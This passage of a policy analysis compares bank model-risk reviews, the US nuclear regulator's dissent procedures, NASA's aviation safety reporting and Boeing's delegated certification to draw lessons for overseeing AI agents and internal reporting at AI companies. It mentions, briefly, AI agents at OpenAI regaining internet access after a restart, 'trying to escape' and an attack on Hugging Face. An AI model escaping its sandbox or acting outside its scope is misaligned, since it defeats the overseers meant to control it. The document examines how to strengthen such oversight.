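| Banks it is meant for | All, according to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over US$30 billion in assets |
| Reviewers | Need incentives, competence and influence, with explicit authority to escalate | Need expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change |
| Use before review | Only where review is not feasible, for example for lack of data, and with other controls | Also possible for "an urgent business need", with suitable controls |
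| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Serious flaws | Restrict or reject the model | Consider adjusting or rebuilding it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The supervisors kept effective challenge but made the new guidance explicitly non-binding. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They had some reason to loosen the timetable for reviews, because checking trivial models every year wastes reviewers' time. In a survey by ProSight, an industry association, nearly a third of institutions reviewed their lowest-risk models when something changed rather than on a fixed schedule.

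The exception for urgent business needs is more worrying. JPMorgan's investment office could have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, when it was over its limit and wanted the new model quickly. A bank that uses the exception is expected to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting the model's use. JPMorgan's reviewers also set a condition, which the office did not meet.

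The supervisors excluded agentic AI and generative AI (which produces text, images or code) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI, such as a system that scores loan applicants, remains covered. The new definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, so it would probably not cover a calculation like Robodebt's income averaging.

Banks must rely on their own risk management to choose suitable controls for AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to answer many of the hardest questions alone. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that in April the supervisors were planning to ask the industry for information about AI models, including agents. Such a request would be an early step towards new guidance. The validation manager interviewed by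 RBC Borealis had thought the existing model rules were broad enough to cover AI but vague about which tests to use.

One argument for the exclusion is that traditional tests could give false reassurance about agents. Reviewers traditionally compare a model's estimates with what later happened, but an agent that sends emails or changes files may not produce estimates. However, the exclusion also leaves banks without specific guidance on the systems they have least experience of controlling.

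### From yearly reviews to agents that act in minutes

A bank's risk model produces a number that somebody usually has to act on before it causes harm, whereas an AI agent can act on its own. JPMorgan's flawed model was in use for about three months before the bank found the problem, and the traders needed much of that time to build their positions. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart in July 2026, so a yearly review would have been no use.

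Review before use would still catch some problems. A reviewer with no stake in the launch could check what the agent is for, which accounts it can use and whether its sandbox can reach the internet. The 2011 guidance also called for a new review after any material change to a model. For an agent, a new underlying model, tool or set of permissions should count as a material change. Reviews would then be far more frequent than most banks are used to.

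Trading limits are a better precedent for controlling a running agent. A bank can measure exposure every day, and a unit over its limit has to cut back even if nobody knows yet what went wrong. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts works similarly.

JPMorgan's case also shows a weakness in such rules, which is that the people bound by a limit may try to change how the organisation measures it. The same could happen with an AI company's monitoring system. A team whose agent keeps setting off alarms will ask for a less sensitive monitor, and sometimes the team will be right. Someone outside the project should decide whether to make the change, and the old setting should stay in place while they test the new one.

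Banks can also learn about problems without anyone complaining. The 2011 guidance told them to record how often staff overruled a model, since frequent overrides suggest that the model needs repair. A company could likewise count how often operators stop an agent or undo its actions. A rising count would prompt an inquiry even if each operator thought their case too minor to report.

An agent's scope is harder to measure than a trading position, though, because it is a mixture of instructions, permissions and things the user left unsaid, rather than a single number like VaR. Some breaches can be defined in advance, such as any connection to the internet from a sealed test. Others need to be judged by a person with the authority to stop the agent. The EU's AI Act similarly calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and authority.

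Bank-style reviewers work too slowly to catch an agent while it is exceeding its scope. They would be more useful after it has stopped, when they could decide whether it is safe to restart. Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, an independent reviewer with the power to refuse could have asked what would keep the agents from trying to escape again, and blocked the tests until somebody had an answer.

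## The US nuclear regulator: a formal procedure for disagreeing

Bank model reviewers are employed to challenge other people's work, but most employees who notice a problem have a different job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, lets almost all its staff dispute its decisions in writing and gives them a reasoned answer. It also expects the companies it regulates to let their workers raise safety concerns. Workers' ability to do so became an urgent issue in the mid-1990s at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut.

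### Millstone and the 1996 policy

George Galatis, an engineer at Millstone, found that staff at one reactor were moving used fuel into a storage pool in a way its licence did not allow. He raised this with his managers, later went to the NRC, and described harassment and retaliation at work. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service. In October the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to bring in an independent body to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. The first reactor did not restart until 1998, and the long shutdown gave the company an unusually strong financial reason to treat dissenters well.

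In May 1996 the NRC published a policy statement on the freedom of nuclear workers to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. It asks companies and their contractors to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to take concerns to their managers or to the regulator. The statement created no new legal duty, but federal rules already barred nuclear companies from punishing workers who raised concerns.

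In an internal study of reprisal, disclosed in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the NRC later named Millstone among the cases behind its 2011 policy on safety culture. The agency still checks companies for what it calls a chilled work environment, where several people, or a whole group, think that raising concerns is unwelcome or will bring reprisals. The NRC (2026) sent the nuclear company Holtec a letter after finding one there during an inspection. In the 2018 study, the agency examined whether it had the same problem itself.

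### From an informal talk to a published decision

An NRC management directive (2023) sets out the steps for filing a differing professional opinion, which disputes a position the agency has already adopted. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft. The table gives the steps and time limits that applied before the agency shortened them in 2026.

| Step | What happens | Working days |
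|---|---|---|
| Informal discussion | The employee talks to their supervisor or to the managers responsible for the position. Nobody has to keep a record | No limit |
| Non-concurrence | Someone who helped to write or review a draft declines to endorse it and explains why in writing | 59, historically |
| Differing professional opinion | The employee describes the disputed position, the danger and an alternative. The programme manager screens the case and may try to settle it informally | 10 for screening, 10 for a settlement |
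| Panel | Usually three experts study the case and write a report | 10 to appoint them, 75 to report |
| Decision | A senior official replies to the employee in writing, with reasons | 30 |
| Appeal | The agency's top staff official, or in some cases the commissioners, reviews the decision | 15 to file, 77 to decide |
| Publication | If the employee asks for it, managers consider releasing the file once the case closes | No limit |

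The steps from filing to decision add up to 135 working days, or 27 weeks. An appeal could take the total past ten months. All these limits are goals, and officials can extend them.

The programme manager, who works in the agency's enforcement office, sets up the panel together with the dissenter, the head of that office and the official who will decide the case. The dissenter can list preferred members, and the panel normally includes one of them. The chair usually comes from a different office and can never be the dissenter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody who helped form the disputed position should serve.

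Before it investigates, the panel writes a short summary of the concerns and asks the dissenter to agree to it. This makes it harder for the panel to answer a different question from the one the employee asked, as OpenAI's executives did over monitoring. The panel is also supposed to disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

The panel only advises, however. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides, and can reject the panel's conclusions but must explain the decision. An employee may therefore persuade three independent experts and still be overruled by the head of the office they criticised. Only an appeal takes the case to someone above that office, and contractors cannot appeal.

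Filing a dissent doesn't suspend a final decision, and dissenters must still carry out the work that follows from it. If a dissent seems to reveal an immediate danger to the public, the directive tells senior officials to act "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. According to an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), even at the draft stage a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before the review of a non-concurrence was finished. Harrison recommended requiring the manager to consult the head of enforcement first.

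An employee who wants to remain anonymous can ask a manager to submit the dissent for them, though the agency warns that it may not be able to protect their identity. In aviation, an outside body can receive some reports instead.

### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck worked on site as the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a plant with two reactors on the Californian coast. In 2008 researchers discovered the Shoreline fault nearby. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the plant's owner, sent the NRC a new study of the local geology in 2011. Peck's dissent, the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, says the study found three faults that could shake the plant much harder than its "safe shutdown earthquake". A plant must be designed to survive this earthquake and still shut down safely.

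Peck's two main criticisms, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, were that PG&E had not fully worked out whether an earthquake on the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and that some of its related calculations used methods the NRC did not accept. He concluded that the plant was operating outside the terms of its licence and that PG&E needed to have it amended. According to New Times, a local newspaper, he argued that the plant should close during that process.

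Peck tried non-concurrence in 2012 and filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013, and the reactors stayed open throughout both procedures. The NRC sent the opinion to Eric Leeds, the director of its reactor office. A panel ruled against Peck, and he appealed. The agency's executive director rejected the appeal, and the NRC released the decision on 10 September 2014, almost 14 months after Peck had filed.

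The agency's main reason was that Diablo Canyon could already withstand the strongest shaking the Shoreline fault was likely to produce. The NRC had earlier accepted an analysis of a larger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, and its specialists judged that the Shoreline fault would not shake the plant harder than that earthquake would. Peck objected that the Hosgri analysis rested on more lenient assumptions, and that the licence did not allow PG&E to use it in place of the safe shutdown earthquake.

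The agency mainly argued that the plant was safe, while Peck argued that the licence required a particular proof of safety that PG&E had not supplied. Both could have been right, because a plant can exceed its authorised scope without being about to fail. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*, Peck noted no immediate or significant safety problem in his dissent, but he thought that operating outside the design limits reduced the margin for error.

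Unlike most of the staff in the other cases, Peck had the access to see the problem and the training to understand it. He could not close a reactor, because that power belonged to the agency. The agency had its own seismologists, and its judgement about the shaking deserves more weight than one inspector's. However, their view of the hazard did not settle what the licence required, and the agency made the final decision on that question even though it had allowed the plant to keep running.

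Peck had asked for his dissent to be public, but the agency still had not released it when the Associated Press reported on it. Friends of the Earth complained about this in *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014). The campaign group later accused the agency of suppressing the dissent for more than a year. The agency keeps a file closed until the case ends, which protects the panel from outside pressure but also prevents the public from weighing the warning while the risk continues.

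By then Peck was teaching reactor technology to other NRC staff. After losing, he wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014) that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* alleges that the NRC harassed and repeatedly investigated an unnamed inspector at Diablo Canyon who had filed several non-concurrences, that it found no wrongdoing, and that his career suffered. The group is a long-standing critic of the agency, and its allegation does not prove that Peck's move to teaching was a penalty. He kept a senior job, and the California Public Utilities Commission later put him forward for the committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon.

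### What users said about their careers

The agency surveyed people who had filed non-concurrences up to the end of 2013. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) says that 75% reported poor appraisals afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

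Those percentages may describe very few people. Government Executive gives no sample size, but 75%, 63% and 25% would match six, five and two people out of eight. The 32% cannot come from eight people, so more people probably answered that question. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply.

The figures for differing professional opinions come from even smaller groups. The NRC blacked them out when it released the study, saying that they might identify people whose dissents were already public. David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, received an unredacted page. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he calculated from the percentages that about nine people had answered in 2013. Everyone who answered the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent. Such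 numbers can show that some dissenters felt punished, but not how common punishment was.

In 2010 the agency's inspector general checked claims that managers had given people lower appraisal scores for filing non-concurrences. In several cases the person's score had fallen in the next appraisal, but the inspector general could not show that the non-concurrence was the cause. This is hard to prove because a manager can nearly always find another reason for a slightly lower score.

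Surveys of the whole staff are a more reliable guide to what employees believed, and Lochbaum says nearly 80% usually replied. According to the NRC study, the share who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although the improvement had stalled after 2009. In the 2015 survey, about a third of employees thought that using the formal procedures harmed a career, and about half did not know. About 62% said they would be willing to use the procedures. About 15% said they would not, and 82% of that group gave fear of the consequences as a reason.

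By contrast, the study found only about five official reports of reprisal in three years. It suggested that employees might expect disbelief, inaction or more retaliation if they complained. A complaint could also end up with the managers it was about. As with Edmondson's hospital units, a low number of reports is poor evidence that little is going wrong.

When the study came out, the NRC had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals against its own staff for raising safety concerns, though for two decades it had told companies to prevent such reprisals. The 2023 directive refers to a newer policy on these complaints. The directive also instructs managers to give dissenters working time to prepare their case and to ensure that dissent does not count against them in appraisals. These rules are sensible but rely on the same managers whose appraisals were in question.

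Agency spokesman David McIntyre responded to the 2013 survey by pointing to the head of the risk analysis division, who had filed a formal objection in January 2014 and still had his job in June. A division head has more standing than a junior inspector, and five months is too short to reveal a missed promotion. But the example shows that at least one manager used the procedure, which probably makes using it look less like rebellion.

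### Faster answers from 2026

Harrison's review collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. Dissenters mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the officials who answer them mostly thought the procedures took too much effort. Congress and the White House have since pushed for speed. In the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, Congress told the agency to keep a dissent's effect on its schedules in proportion to the safety issue at stake. A 2025 executive order called for wider reform of the NRC.

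On 6 March 2026 the agency introduced much shorter targets. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency now aims to resolve a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 working days and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21, down from an earlier goal of 135. Staff assigned to a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish. The agency will also check whether it has already answered the same point and use a new screening tool to rank each dissent by its importance for safety. Two trials of the new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 working days.

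Much of this should help dissenters too. People who wait a year for an answer may reasonably conclude that nobody cares, and even conscientious reviewers will be slow if they fit a dissent around their normal work. The agency receives only about ten formal dissents a year, so it can give each one some full-time attention. Mike King, its executive director for operations, says the reviews will be just as thorough.

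The screening tool worries me less for what it does with trivial disputes than for what it does with unclear ones.

Safety disputes are often about how serious the danger is, but the ranking has to be made before anyone has studied the evidence. Peck's dissent noted no immediate safety problem, so a tool like this might well have given it a low rank and few resources. Yet he was arguing that nobody could be sure of the plant's safety margin until PG&E had done the missing analysis. A panel also probably could not have reviewed the geology, the licence and decades of earlier decisions in 21 working days.

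The new targets came while the agency was rewriting many of its safety rules. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC's chairman about 27 planned changes to its regulations. In the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they asked for every formal dissent that staff had filed on the reforms and management's replies. They could request these specific documents because the procedures leave a written record.

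### What a losing dissent achieves

A dissenter who loses still gets an answer that other people can check. The agency had to state why it thought Diablo Canyon was safe, and once the file was public, seismologists, journalists and local residents could judge its reasons. By contrast, nobody had to give David Mason a written answer to his advice against Robodebt.

Dissenters also win some individual points. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerns a dissent about an inspection that followed an illegal waste shipment from a plant in Washington state. The inspectors had accepted the owner's check for similar problems elsewhere. The panel "could not understand the rationale" for accepting it and upheld the dissenter's point.

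Senior NRC managers told Harrison that they would keep the procedures even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal reply. That view is risky, because staff who see every dissenter lose will conclude that filing is futile, even if the replies are courteous. An organisation should therefore publish how often dissents change something, including partial successes like the one at Columbia.

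### Too slow for a system that is already acting

Even in the nuclear industry, a dissent can be resolved too late to affect the decision. In late 2016 an emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without it, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes the dissents that NRC staff filed against the agency's approval. A review lasting 135 working days would have ended long after the 62-day period.

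AI agents leave far less time, and no panel could realistically work fast enough to replace the authority to stop a system. If an OpenAI employee had filed a dissent when the cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July 2026, and the company had answered as quickly as the NRC did in its two trials, the answer would have come around 16 July, three days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Like a bank-style review, a dissent procedure is better suited to deciding whether to restart a system after a stop. An AI company could let any employee who worked on the incident refuse in writing to endorse the restart, and keep the system off until someone outside the project had answered the objection. The NRC's procedures lack this automatic pause. One mistaken employee could hold up an important project this way, so the company would need a short deadline for the answer and a rule against refiling the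 same objection without new evidence. The system would have to stay off if the deadline passed without an answer, because otherwise managers could override an objection by waiting.

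## Aviation: protection for people who report, and pressure on Boeing's safety engineers

Employees who file a dissent at the nuclear regulator challenge their own employer, usually under their own names. American pilots and mechanics can instead report a hazard, even one they caused, to an outside body that removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, also relies on some Boeing employees to certify the company's aircraft on its behalf. These employees can refuse to sign, but Boeing pays their salaries.

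### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

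The FAA opened a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had good reason to distrust it, because a useful report often describes the reporter's own mistake, and the FAA can fine pilots or suspend the certificates they need to fly. The agency recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). So it asked NASA, which researches aviation safety but does not punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding.

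### From a report to an alert

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles a report:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A separate strip on the form holds their name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report for crimes and accidents. It sends any that it finds to the FAA and to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, with the names still attached.
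3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to ask the reporter for more detail. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy.
4. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to deal with it.

NASA also publishes many of the anonymous accounts in a database and a monthly newsletter. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots, so reports reach people who understand them, whereas Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt apparently never did.

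NASA cannot order anyone to fix the hazard. Nor does the reporter receive the reasoned written answer that the nuclear regulator owes its dissenters.

### What the protection covers

Reporters have two separate protections. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or information derived from one, to penalise anyone, except where the information concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same event from another source, such as radar. In that case it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but under its own policy it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

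- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or an FAA action showing that the person lacked qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

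The stamped strip is the proof, so NASA does not need to keep a list of names. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

An incident in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) shows how the conditions work. A private pilot flying up the Californian coast called air traffic control at least four times and heard no reply. The pilot descended to pass beneath the outer ring of the controlled airspace around Monterey, then turned to follow the shoreline and strayed into the central zone, which extends to the ground. The pilot noticed, turned round and left after about a minute.

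If the FAA identified the aircraft from its broadcast position signals, it could record a violation. But it would impose no fine or suspension if the pilot had no violation in the previous five years and reported to NASA within 10 days. The 10 days would start on the day of the flight, because the pilot realised the mistake in the air.

Suppose a second pilot also gets no reply, sees the central zone on the map and cuts through it to save time. This pilot flies the same half mile and reports it that evening, but does not qualify because the violation was deliberate. The FAA still could not use the report to NASA as evidence, but it could impose a penalty based on the position signals.

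### Two million reports and an unknown number of errors

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports. NASA says the reporting system contributed a good deal to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts crews to essential duties during critical parts of a flight, and to the origins of a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. NASA is assessing its own programme here, and it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

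Voluntary reports also cannot show how often an event occurs. The June figure was more than a third higher than the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026. The increase might reflect more hazardous flying, more flights, or more people willing to report. The waiver probably distorts the mix of reports too, since pilots have the most reason to file when they think the FAA has noticed their mistake. NASA does not check whether the accounts are true.

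A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a separate reporting programme whose monthly total fell from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that flying had become safer, that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, and that people might be reporting less. As in Edmondson's hospital units, only an independent count could settle the matter.

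The reporting system is much better at finding hazards than at counting them, because one report can be enough to reveal a hazard. If the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 had been able to warn other airlines, TWA's pilots might have known about the danger.

But people may report a hazard repeatedly without getting it fixed, and anonymity and a waiver do not make reporting feel less futile when that happens. In the same NASA newsletter as the Monterey incident, a controller described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on approach to Teterboro, near New York. The controller was "absolutely begging" someone to review the approach and wrote that colleagues had "been screaming about this for years".

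### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

The FAA lets companies do some of its certification work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing has had this authority since 2009, and by 2021 about 1,400 of its employees belonged to the unit that used it. Some of them assess whether a design meets the rules. Others inspect finished aircraft and, when the FAA allows it, issue the airworthiness certificate that confirms each one is safe to operate.

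A unit member who finds that an aircraft breaks the rules can refuse to approve it, a stop authority that people who report to NASA don't have. But the member is supposed to represent the FAA while working for Boeing, which wants the approval. A refusal may delay a delivery and cost Boeing money.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, at the height of certification work on its 737 MAX. AviTrader gives the sample as 523 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. They blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to the FAA and their role as Boeing's own experts.

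Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But 29% were worried about the consequences of doing so, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the members of Congress who led the committee's inquiry. Since most people evidently knew how to report, more training in the procedure would have done little for those who were afraid to use it.

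BloombergQuint reports that the survey covered staff working on several airliners, not only the MAX. The survey measured perceived pressure, not how often anyone approved something they should have rejected. Still, an average of two in five is high for a group whose job is to make independent judgements.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. According to investigations described by Aviacionaldia (2021), Boeing made MCAS significantly more dangerous when it redesigned the software during development, and Boeing employees approved the final design.

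Some people who had the power to object did not know enough to use it. The House committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* says that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, and that Boeing withheld the test result from the FAA, airlines and pilots. A regulator's representative cannot use a veto well if the company keeps such information from the regulator.

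The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. Their position is compatible with the committee's, which was that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. The 2016 survey does not show that pressure caused any particular employee to approve MCAS.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, saw that workers were exhausted and were bypassing established processes. He understood the danger but had no authority to halt production. In June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, and recommended a temporary shutdown. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but Boeing kept raising production. Pierson retired early that August, mainly because he thought management was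 not taking his concerns seriously.

Pierson wrote to Boeing's board in February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, and received no reply. He says he knows of no production fault that contributed to either crash, so his case is not an example of Boeing ignoring a correct prediction. It still shows that a prompt, polite answer is of little use if the person who gives it does not act.

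### Fines and the 2020 reform law

In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing US$1.25 million, alleging that managers had pressured unit members at its South Carolina plant (FAA, 2020). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, employees in two of the units had also reported to managers outside the approved structure from November 2017 to July 2019. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay US$6.6 million to settle these and other allegations.

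Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in late 2020. The law allows the FAA to impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members, the company staff who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. It also required a panel of outside experts to examine safety management at Boeing.

Pressure remained a concern after the law passed. Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, reports that in a mid-2021 FAA survey, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed (11 of only 32) raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Even if the FAA had chosen them at random, the true share in the whole unit could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

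The expert panel had much more evidence, including seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, concluded that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising the unit's management, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to furlough. The panel thought this affected how well the unit's members could do their work. Employees who know that a refusal to sign could count against them later can feel pressure to sign even if no manager orders them to.

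The conflict also exists at other manufacturers. An employee of the engine maker GE told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass those tests.

### Boeing regains its authority, 2025 and 2026

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. On 26 September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks.

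Two weeks earlier the FAA had proposed fines of US$3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The period included the January 2024 flight on which a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. The FAA found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had determined did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA's statement doesn't identify the member or describe any later effect on their career. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed fines and pointed to the safety plan it had introduced in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025).

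The fines were the most the law allowed and also covered hundreds of other violations, yet they totaled less than the price of one 737 MAX. Fining the company also doesn't directly help an employee whose manager later ranks them lower.

In July 2026 the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority to issue all the certificates for both aircraft. It said that quality findings on the aircraft over the previous eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificate. This comparison was better evidence than a promise from Boeing, but it didn't measure whether unit members felt free to refuse. Boeing's managers also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, which gave them a strong reason to behave well during the trial.

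The FAA says it will keep observing Boeing's safety culture. It has also done more of the most sensitive design work itself. The FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical systems for the 737 MAX 7, a shorter version that it approved in August 2026.

Commercial pressure on the unit may now grow. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA supported a rise in production from 42 to 47 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing was still struggling to reach 47 in November and said it would not rush, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Boeing was also preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial aircraft business, partly through layoffs. Employees will be especially aware of how managers rank them, though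 nothing suggests that Boeing will use the cuts to punish unit members. The Transportation Department's inspector general has meanwhile opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers.

### Protected reports and the power to refuse

| | Reports to NASA | Boeing's unit members |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who sees an aviation hazard | Employees with delegated authority |
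| Who judges the concern | NASA's analysts, then an organisation that can act | The member, under FAA rules |
| What it stops at once | Nothing | The approval of a design or an aircraft |
| Who bears the cost of acting | Whoever agrees to fix the hazard | Boeing, which also employs the member |
| Main protection | Anonymity and a waiver of some FAA penalties | Management rules, and fines on Boeing for undue pressure |

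AI companies could benefit from a shared reporting system like NASA's because similar hazards arise at different companies. An anonymous alert about what OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 could have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests almost two months earlier.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of people may have watched a particular AI test, while thousands of pilots fly the same routes. Even with names removed, a manager who recognised the incident could still identify the person who reported it. The body that receives the reports would probably have to leave out technical details or combine accounts from several companies, which would make some alerts less useful.

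The waiver would also need to come from the employer, because the FAA's policy restricts only the FAA's own penalties and AI engineers have no flying certificate to lose. The employer would have to promise that an honest mistake, such as giving an agent too much access, will not count against engineers who report it within a fixed time. Like the FAA, it could exclude deliberate violations.

Anonymity or a waiver would not stop an AI agent that is already acting outside its scope, and Boeing's experience suggests that giving staff the authority to stop it is not enough. Someone outside the project should decide those staff members' pay and promotion and whether they are laid off. If one of them refuses a request, managers should not be able to take it to a more willing colleague. An outside body could also employ these staff, which would remove the conflict over pay, but they would still depend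 on the company for information.

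## Reporting channels inside AI companies

An employee who notices overreach at an AI company will usually report it to the company itself, because AI has no established equivalent of the reporting system NASA runs for pilots. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its rules for handling such reports, after a public dispute over what its former employees could say.

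### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company, if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The Information reports that the practice got OpenAI into trouble in May 2024. Former employees who publicly warned about a safety problem risked losing a lot of money.

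The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". According to TechRepublic, they asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations
- support open criticism of risks, while protecting trade secrets
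- end retaliation against whistleblowers.

OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed the letter, credited the company for this but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

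OpenAI's confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures by staff, according to its answers to a survey published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It said it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides had agreed to them. It has had an anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's own compliance team manages the line, so it doesn't give staff the route to an independent organisation that the letter's signatories wanted.

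### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced a three-page version. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. It mentions former employees only in its terms for the European Union. OpenAI treats reports about misconduct differently from reports about AI safety.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
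| What it covers | Breaches of the law or company policy, and workplace dangers | A good-faith belief that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
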